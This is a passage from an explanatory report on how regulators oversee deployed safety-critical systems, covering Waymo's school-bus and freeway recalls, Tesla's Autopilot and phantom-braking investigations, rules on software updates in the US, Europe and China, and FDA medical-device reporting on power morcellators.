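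NHTSA had also been pressing Waymo. On 24 November the director of its defects office, Topka (2025), asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had paused service, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses, and the company filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. As with Avride, the engineers had finished the repair before the recall, but the filing put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a declared remedy to check.

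### Why the counts differ

The published counts of violations cover different periods and different things:

| Who counted | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | August to late October 2025 | 12 | All violations caught by its bus cameras |
| Austin school district | August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | The same |
| Austin school district | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 | The same |
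| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 | Citations it attributes to the August update |
| Atlanta schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 | All recorded violations |

The Atlanta figure comes from Education Week (2026). Later news stories that give six for Atlanta and 19 for Austin appear to repeat older totals.

The two counts of 12 match only by coincidence. The district's 12 were all the violations it had found by late October, while Waymo's 12 run to mid-November and include only those it blames on the August update. At least seven of the district's 19 violations therefore remain unexplained, and more do if any of Waymo's 12 were in Atlanta. Some of the seven may have happened before most cars had the update. If so, robotaxis were already passing school buses for some other reason, and the update made an existing problem worse.

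The footage also suggests more than one cause. Koopman objected that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit the many videos in which the car never visibly slows down. NewsNation reporters who reviewed the Austin videos described some cars that drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and then stopped abruptly beside the bus, and others that stopped briefly before going around. A car that stops too late has probably recognized the bus's signals too late, which is a different fault from stopping correctly and then moving off. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said its car was leaving a driveway that the bus was blocking, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible.

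Waymo's recall report supports this reading. District officials showed the company evidence of the 1 December violation on 4 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Six days later, Waymo reported that the last citation related to the fault dated from 14 November. Waymo evidently believed that something else had caused the 1 December violation, but the report doesn't discuss it. The report mentions that the November software included "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses, so the engineers may already have been working on more than one problem.

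### A wrong answer from a remote worker

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that there were two or three more violations after the test. A test like this can show that a car doesn't recognize a particular pattern of lights, but it is far too small to rule out a rare failure. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

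A parking-lot test of the software also could not be expected to reveal what happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the incident from video. Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

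The November fix could not have prevented this. It stopped the software from setting off again to clear the way, but this car waited and moved only after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Preventing a repeat might require clearer video for remote workers, better training, or a rule that the car stays put when its sensors disagree with the worker's answer. NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible weak point. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote staff used to decide that a car could proceed past a stopped bus.

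Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that month that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman's rough comparison suggests the opposite. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, while he put the figure for human drivers at around one per 100. But Waymo's cars averaged about 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times as much as an ordinary car, and adjusting for that reduces the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. Robotaxis also spend more of their time on city streets where buses stop, which could shrink the gap further. The public figures don't show who does better, but they don't support Peña's claim.

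Koopman also argued that people learn faster than the robotaxis did, because about 98 percent of drivers ticketed in Austin that semester did not get a second ticket. That is weak evidence of learning. If only about 1 percent of drivers get a ticket in a semester, nearly all ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they learned nothing from the first.

The NTSB opened its investigation in January and later added a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed a bus loading children, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of any of the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

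### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into the November 2025 fix, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the opening document. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

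NHTSA's statement implies that the public record is missing many incidents. The Austin district's published count includes 19 violations before the fix was complete and about six or seven known ones afterward. If NHTSA included all 19, it must know of at least 20 later incidents, most of which would be missing from the district's count. Waymo's records are a likely source of the additional incidents, because the agency had asked the company for every alleged incident it knew of. The opening document lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the number that came from Waymo and the overall total are confidential.

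The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the fleet drove much more afterward. It covered about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the rate per mile would have fallen by almost three-quarters. The best measure of exposure is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025 and could use it to calculate how often the cars failed before and after the update.

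Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is complete, and Austin's cameras have kept working as before, it is strong evidence that Waymo's later changes worked much better than the November fix. The district was recording 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025, which would have meant about 30 over the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. But Waymo is cited only when a camera or a police officer catches the car, and the first known event of September 2025 did not lead to a citation.

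NHTSA will also need to separate later incidents in which the car never slowed down from those in which a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Because these faults need different fixes, better recognition of flashing lights or retraining of remote workers could each lower the total while leaving the other fault across the fleet.

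## Software updates as recalls: the United States, Europe and China

Avride and Waymo both repaired their software before they declared a recall. Under the US Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA when it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect or don't meet a federal standard. The notice is due within five working days of when the manufacturer knew, or should have known, about the problem. This duty depends on the defect and not on the method of repair, so a company that sends a fix over the mobile network owes the same notice as one that replaces a part in a workshop, even if every car already has the new software.

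### Tesla's emergency-light update

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating why Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. It had identified a dozen crashes, most of them after dark, which injured 17 people and killed one. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in low light, warn the driver and change speed.

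On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice. The agency asked which incidents had prompted Tesla's update, which cars could not receive it, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal grounds. The agency also asked how the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. This question is an easy way to test a repair, and it was informative in the later investigation of crashes in glare and dust.

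The public learned little from the exchange. Tesla had submitted a partial response to an earlier set of questions and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential*).

The rule is hard to apply because it requires distinguishing between repairing a defect and improving a product. Tesla released its update weeks after NHTSA began investigating the kind of crash the update addressed, which makes it look like a repair. But if regulators treated every improvement as an admission of a defect, companies would have a reason to delay improvements. In Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, Koopman said that every company now risked NHTSA coming back weeks after an update and calling it a "stealth recall".

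A recall adds disclosure and oversight that a quiet update lacks. The company has to describe the defect and the remedy in a public report, write to every owner and pay for the repair. NHTSA checks that the recall covers all the affected vehicles, and used-car buyers can find out about the problem. The company must then report its progress for eight quarters and three further years, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). If NHTSA later opens a recall query, it can test the specific remedy the company declared.

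The recall process does not have to delay a repair. On 24 October 2021 Tesla withdrew a test version of FSD less than a day after releasing it, because users had complained of false collision warnings. It filed a recall for the fault a few days later.

### The Autopilot recall

The investigation of emergency-vehicle crashes grew into a much larger one about whether Autopilot keeps drivers attentive. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups: 211 frontal collisions, 145 crashes in which the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and 111 in which the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car ran off the road. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

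Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of those, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, according to NHTSA. Yet drivers who crashed had been meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A Level 2 system is allowed to miss a parked fire engine, because a human is supposed to be watching. The defect, as NHTSA saw it, was that Autopilot steered and braked well enough to win drivers' trust but did too little to make sure they kept watching. Its steering also resisted small corrections by the driver and switched off if the driver persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

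NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. Its defect report conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
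|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that the automatic steering is off | An optional setting that starts steering and cruise control with one pull of the lever, and cancels both if the driver overrides the steering |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
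| Drivers ignore repeated warnings | A one-week suspension after Autopilot has shut itself off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Tesla distributed this remedy very quickly. The first quarterly report, filed on 1 May 2024, counted 1,821,966 remedied cars, or 90 percent. By January 2026 the figure was 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that another Tesla software recall, for a hood that could be unlatched without the car detecting it, reached 99.3 percent of 1.85 million cars in under two years. Recalls that need a workshop visit remedy a smaller share of cars. Tesla recalled 487 cars because an air bag might tear, and had remedied a quarter of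 them by the first report and three-quarters after about 17 months, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026).

So a software recall largely solves the problem of getting a repair to every copy. But the number measures installations, and a car counts as "remedied" even if its new one-pull setting has never been switched on.

### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for opening the query.

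The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering, so all three old patterns had continued. The recall query lists no injuries from these crashes.

The twenty crashes show that the remedy didn't eliminate the problem, though it may still have reduced it. In its last full year of crash data before the recall, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month, an apparent fall of almost three-quarters that may be partly real. But many cars didn't have the remedy for that whole period, the count was preliminary, and Tesla was submitting some crash reports months late, so the comparison could easily change once the missing reports arrived.

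NHTSA's engineers also tested cars that had received the software fix. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began. This test is more direct evidence than a crash count because it needs no crashes or mileage, but it doesn't show what the new software does when the camera has a view of the driver's face.

NHTSA's most visible concern was the one-pull setting. Under the old arrangement, one pull of the lever started cruise control and a second added steering. A driver who nudged the wheel could cancel the steering while the car kept its speed, and might not notice for several seconds. Of the 55 crashes after such an override that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after it. The new setting is a sensible fix because it slows the car noticeably when the driver overrides the steering. But Tesla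 left it off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could switch between the two settings while driving.

One reason to leave the default alone is that changing overnight how two million people start Autopilot could confuse them. It would take a trial with real drivers to find out, and NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had run one. Koopman told Transport Topics, in *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, that he "struggled to believe" much analysis lay behind the claim that the changes would improve safety.

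Tesla had meanwhile released two further updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both conditions with the company before the recall. It asked why the updates weren't part of the remedy, essentially the same question it had asked about emergency lights in 2021. An update outside the recall comes with no public defect report or installation figures. If crashes then fall, it is also harder to tell which change caused the drop.

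The agency asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for the number of cars using the one-pull setting. These data could settle whether the remedy prevents crashes. Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024, but an extension memo from NHTSA (2024) shows that the company was still sending attachments in September. NHTSA has published neither a closing document nor a finding, so the query appears to be open more than two and a half years after it began, and the public still doesn't know the answer. Installation of the remedy rose from 90 percent to almost 99 percent over that period.

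### Phantom braking: a repair that seems to have worked

Another Tesla investigation ended better. In late 2021 owners began complaining that their cars braked hard on the highway for no reason, which they called phantom braking. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Typically the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver stopped the braking by pressing the accelerator. This often happened in sunshine with shadows across the road. Some of the data fitted the theory that the fault came from Tesla's switch to relying on cameras alone in mid-2021.

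Tesla released updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The agency found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026. It announced the closure on 2 July, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). There was no recall, but NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

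Deploy-then-fix oversight worked here in several respects. Owners noticed the fault and knew what had caused it, because nothing else in a car brakes by itself when the road ahead is clear. Many complained, and an analyst spotted the trend within about three months. The first repair was released within weeks of the investigation opening, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The fault was also common. NHTSA counted 25,900 vehicles with reports, almost 4 percent of those under investigation. Only 1,182 of them, about one in 22, appeared in owners' complaints to NHTSA, while 25,731 appeared in Tesla's own data. A fault a thousand times rarer would have affected about 26 vehicles, and at the same reporting rate NHTSA would have expected about one complaint.

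### How far complaints can prove a repair

Between New Year and mid-February 2022, complaints arrived at a rate of more than 1,600 a year, so 45 in a year is a drop of about 97 percent. But the rate of reports is the harm rate multiplied by the share of harms that people report, and an update changes only the harm rate. Complaints would also fall by 97 percent if the braking became 70 percent less frequent and drivers became 90 percent less likely to report it.

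Drivers had reasons to stop reporting. NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around events such as an earlier Tesla recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation, but such publicity fades. Owners also get used to a fault, learn to keep a foot over the accelerator, or stop using cruise control on the roads where it happens. Those who have already complained have little reason to do so again.

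Those effects probably don't explain the whole fall. The drop is too steep and has lasted too long, through four years in which Tesla sold many more cars and the press kept writing about them. A sharp fall right after the March 2022 update would point to the software, but a slow decline over two years would fit fading interest just as well. NHTSA's closing summary gives no yearly counts for 2022 and 2023, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

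Tesla could answer the question without relying on complaints. Its cars can record when they brake and what their cameras see, so the company could count sudden decelerations on a clear road per million miles, before and after each update. If it sent an update to half the fleet a few weeks early, it could compare the two halves over the same period, so that publicity and weather would be the same for both.

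Complaints also don't reveal the new problems a repair may cause. An update can make software less prone to brake for shadows, but the software may then brake too late for a real obstacle. Owners who had complained about phantom braking would welcome the update, while any resulting frontal crashes would appear in a different set of records.

### Waymo's recalls for floods and freeway closures

A company that doesn't yet have a repair can stop using the system where it fails. Waymo did this twice in 2026.

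On 20 April an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mile-per-hour limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems and describes the restriction as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. In its reply, NHTSA marked the remedy "not supplied" and required an amended report once Waymo had a remedy.

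A single event was enough, as it should have been with Cruise, because driving into a flood is plainly wrong. The restriction was faster than any software repair could have been, because it needed only a decision and a map, while engineers need weeks to change how a car judges the depth of water and to test the result. But it did not change how the car behaves in front of a flood, so it protects people only as far as Waymo can predict where the water will be.

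The second case was easier to contain because maps show where the freeways are. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones, and recalled 3,871 systems in June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the freeway restriction as the interim measure. Waymo promised software that would detect and avoid such zones.

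Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

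The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the incidents that led to the ban came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", which had followed similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo responded that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit on Route 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then paused freeway rides everywhere else too. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

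The restriction worked while it lasted, since a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway work zone. After Waymo lifted it, the same kind of incident happened again despite the company's recall and changes, as had happened with the school buses. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but three cars entering one closure suggests a shared fault. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

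California acted within a week because Waymo needs a state permit. Recent state rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without grounding the fleet, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The order also put the burden of proof on Waymo. In a recall, the company declares its remedy and NHTSA has to show that it is inadequate, but under the order Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return. By the rule of three, 300 closures without an incursion would show a failure rate below one in 100. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which could supply such evidence if Waymo also counts the times the specialists had to take over.

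### Europe's check before an update ships

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Remote updates complicate this system because, after a few of them, a car may no longer match the type the authority approved. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem.

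The regulation first requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for preparing and releasing updates. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For every update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive it and check whether it is compatible with them. It must also assess whether the update affects any approved system, adds or changes functions, or interferes with anything else the car needs to drive safely. The manufacturer must keep records of all this for the authority.

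The car itself must also protect updates against tampering and tell the user what an update is for. If an installation fails, the car must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

Approved software also carries an identification number for each regulation it helps the car meet. The number for steering software, for instance, is tied to UN Regulation 79. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. The manufacturer must change the number when a modification requires the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

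Whether an update needs approval depends on what it changes. A manufacturer can add a music app without approval, but it would need approval to change how long a driver may keep their hands off the wheel before a warning sounds, because Regulation 79 limits that time. The manufacturer would have to submit the change to the approval authority, which would decide whether to extend the existing approval or require a new one. It could not release the update until it had that approval.

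This system would have made parts of the Tesla investigations easier. In the low-visibility case, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released its update or which cars had it. A European manufacturer must be able to show both. However, the identification number changes only when the approval does, so two cars with the same number can be running different software.

The larger weakness is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment of what an update affects. The regulation would have required Waymo's engineers to look for interactions like the one behind the school-bus fault, but they would still have had to think of that interaction.

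### Filing and approval in China

China goes further and requires manufacturers to file updates with the authorities before releasing them. The requirement is in a joint notice on approvals, recalls and remote updates for connected cars, which China's industry ministry and market regulator issued in February 2025. If an update changes the main technical parameters of an approved vehicle, the manufacturer must first get the approval changed. Manufacturers also can't use updates to add automated driving functions that the ministry hasn't approved.

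In China, as in the United States, repairing a defect remotely still counts as a recall, and the manufacturer must file a recall plan with the market regulator. The regulator ruled in 2020 that if a remote repair fails to remove the defect or creates a new one, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles again.

Filing updates before release closes the gap that the 2021 dispute with Tesla exposed. NHTSA found out about the emergency-light update after cars had received it, and then had to ask whether it was a repair. Chinese officials receive a description of each update first and can compare it with complaints and crashes. It is unclear whether they do. Companies determine how informative each filing is, and a large industry produces many filings.

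| | United States | UN Regulation 156 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | No advance notice | Manufacturer assesses and records it | Manufacturer files it first |
| Update that changes an approved feature | No advance approval, but the car must still meet federal standards | Authority extends the approval or grants a new one | Authority approves the change |
| Update that repairs a safety defect | Recall notice within five working days | National recall rules apply as well | Recall plan filed with the market regulator |
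| Main risk | A repair goes unnoticed or untested | The manufacturer misjudges what the update affects | Reviews delay a repair, or become a formality |

### What a delay costs

The American approach is the fastest, and speed matters when a fault is hurting people. If a fault causes two serious harms a month, a regulator who spends a month reviewing the repair allows two more. Suppose a bad update causes 30 harms before anyone finds and removes its fault. The review then prevents as many harms as it allows if it stops one bad update for every 15 repairs it delays.

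A reviewer might catch crude faults before an update is released, but a company can also catch these by releasing the update to a few cars first. Both methods will usually miss a fault that appears once in ten million miles. Advance review is therefore more useful for checking what a company has changed, and whether it has tested the change, than for finding rare failures.

Delay also matters less if the company can make the system safe while it waits. Waymo's flood restriction took effect within hours, so a reviewer could have spent a month on the permanent repair without cars driving into water in the meantime. Regulators could let companies impose restrictions at once but require approval before they lift them. California now requires roughly this of Waymo on freeways. The rule would be harder to apply to a Level 2 system in two million private cars, whose owners paid for the feature and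 would notice its absence. And a restriction can't replace a repair when the fault is in something the car always needs, such as its brakes. In those cases, a regulator needs either a fast track or an advance agreement on which changes the company may make without approval. The FDA uses such agreements for some medical devices.

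## Medical-device reports: power morcellators and metal hips

The FDA was collecting reports of harm from medical devices long before NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order. Its database, MAUDE, has hospital reports going back to 1991. That year the FDA cleared the first power morcellator, a surgical tool that could spread an undetected cancer, but it didn't receive a report of that harm for more than 22 years. Australia identified a faulty metal hip within about four years because it kept a record of every hip implant and every repeat operation.

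### Who must report, and by when

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the reporting duties in *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017):

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that call for urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |
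| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Patients and individual doctors may report, but have no duty to. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

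The deadlines run from the day a company or hospital learns of information reasonably suggesting that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, so a harm that nobody connects to the device never becomes reportable. Reporting under NHTSA's order does not depend on evidence of such a connection.

MAUDE combines the mandatory and voluntary reports, including those on AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers submit more than 95 percent of them, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. The FDA warns in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that nobody can determine how common a harm is, or what caused it, from these reports alone. Many events go unreported, some reports contain errors, and nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. MAUDE also has no data on how often people use each device. *Real-World Medical Device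 Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects the rectum during prostate radiotherapy, had to rely on the manufacturer for annual sales figures.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sets shorter deadlines. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, manufacturers have two days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a plan for collecting data on each device in use and to report a significant rise in minor incidents. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write regular safety reports that include sales and an estimate of how many people use the device. European regulators can therefore get the exposure figures that MAUDE lacks, although the manufacturer still designs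 the plan and gathers the data.

### Reports that arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how well manufacturers keep to the 30-day deadline. They analyzed 4.43 million reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

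| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Nearly 30 percent of the reports were late or lacked valid dates. About 600,000, or 13.5 percent, were definitely late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the publisher's summary, states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but the timing of more than half of those is unknown. The paper, as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025), describes them as "not demonstrably submitted" in time.

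Companies reported deaths late less often (7 percent) than injuries (13 percent) or malfunctions (14 percent). But among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent were late for the highest-risk class of devices, compared with 6.9 percent for the lowest-risk class. The study relies on dates that the companies supplied, so a company that misstated when it learned of an event could appear to have reported on time.

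Three manufacturers sent 54.8 percent of the late reports, and 13 devices accounted for 50.4 percent, according to Medical Device Network. Late reporting should therefore be fairly easy to reduce, since the FDA could more than halve it by getting three companies to comply. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters, followed by enforcement action.

BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports. It told MedTech Dive that these came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had delayed reporting. If so, BD resembles Tesla, whose search of its older data also produced late reports. The Philips case is more troubling. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators in 2021 because the foam inside them was breaking down, and journalists found that it had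 accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA.

### Reports that never arrive

A study of late reports covers only those that eventually arrived, and nobody has a reliable figure for the harms that were never reported. Surveys give a rough indication. In the studies that Bhosale and colleagues pooled, about 45 percent of health professionals had encountered a harm involving a device, but only 17 percent had ever reported one. This suggests that fewer than four in ten of those who had encountered a harm had reported any. The share of harms reported is probably lower, because a nurse who saw ten and reported one counts as a reporter. But the two averages come from different numbers of studies with widely varying results, and respondents could count only the harms they had recognized.

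In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 US hospitals where it knew of harms from devices but had found no matching reports in MAUDE. According to GAO, some hospitals had failed to report deaths or serious injuries, and staff often didn't know the rules. The FDA believed these hospitals were not unusual, but it had chosen them because of known problems, so the results can't be used to estimate a national rate. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research and policy, reported that the agency decided not to punish the hospitals.

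A better estimate needs an independent count of the harms. Enough data exist to make a rough one for power morcellators.

### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is a spinning blade inside a tube. It cuts tissue into pieces that a surgeon can remove through a small incision, so the patient recovers faster. Gynecologists used it to take out the uterus, or just the fibroids, which are noncancerous growths that most women develop at some point. Occasionally an apparent fibroid is a uterine sarcoma, an aggressive cancer that is hard to diagnose before surgery. The blade can then scatter cancerous tissue through the abdomen and greatly reduce the woman's chance of long-term survival.

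The FDA cleared 25 power morcellators between 1991 and 2014. Its clearance process requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency compared the first morcellator with a tool for surgery on knees and other joints, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a danger specific to the uterus. The FDA reviewed performance data, such as electrical safety and component wear, for 11 of the 25 devices.

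The FDA knew from the start that morcellators could scatter tissue. The labels of 12 devices recommended cutting up tissue inside a bag if it was known or suspected to be cancerous, but this did not protect women with unsuspected cancers. The FDA thought such cancers were very rare. Published estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 women with presumed fibroids. GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned scattered tissue or the need to remove every fragment, but none estimated the risk. A 2012 study of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital found hidden sarcomas at nine times the rate doctors were quoting to patients. That should have been a warning, although the study's rate was based on a single case.

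In November 2013, the FDA first heard of a case in which a morcellator may have spread a woman's cancer. In December, *The Wall Street Journal* published an article about the case, and the agency received its first formal reports. The Cancer Letter's *GAO report* (2017) credits the press and a campaign by two doctors, Amy Reed and her husband Hooman Noorchashm, with prompting the FDA to act. Reed had undergone morcellation herself and died in May 2017 of a cancer that it had worsened, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA affirms warning against surgical device blamed for spreading uterine cancer* (2017).

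In April 2014 the FDA estimated that about one in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden uterine sarcoma, and discouraged using morcellators in these operations. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon began withdrawing its morcellators worldwide in July. In November the FDA warned against using morcellators in most women with fibroids and recommended a boxed warning on the label.

A professional society objected that the FDA had missed relevant studies and that the risk was closer to one in 1,500 or 2,000. The FDA acknowledged that it had used few studies, but answered that newer ones generally agreed with its figure. All nine studies behind the estimate dated from 2011 or earlier, so the evidence of a higher risk had existed for at least two years before the first report. The reports and the publicity gave the FDA a reason to collect that evidence.

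Surgeons responded to the warnings by reducing their use of power morcellators from 13.5 percent of minimally invasive hysterectomies to under 3 percent. The study that measured this decline did not find the increase in complications from open surgery that some gynecologists had feared. When GAO wrote its report, one professional society knew of no reliable data showing that power morcellators spread tissue any worse than cutting it by hand. In *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators*, the FDA has since cited several studies in which women with hidden sarcomas lived for less time without cancer after power morcellation than after manual cutting or no cutting, though it acknowledges that the studies have limitations.

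### Why doctors didn't blame the device

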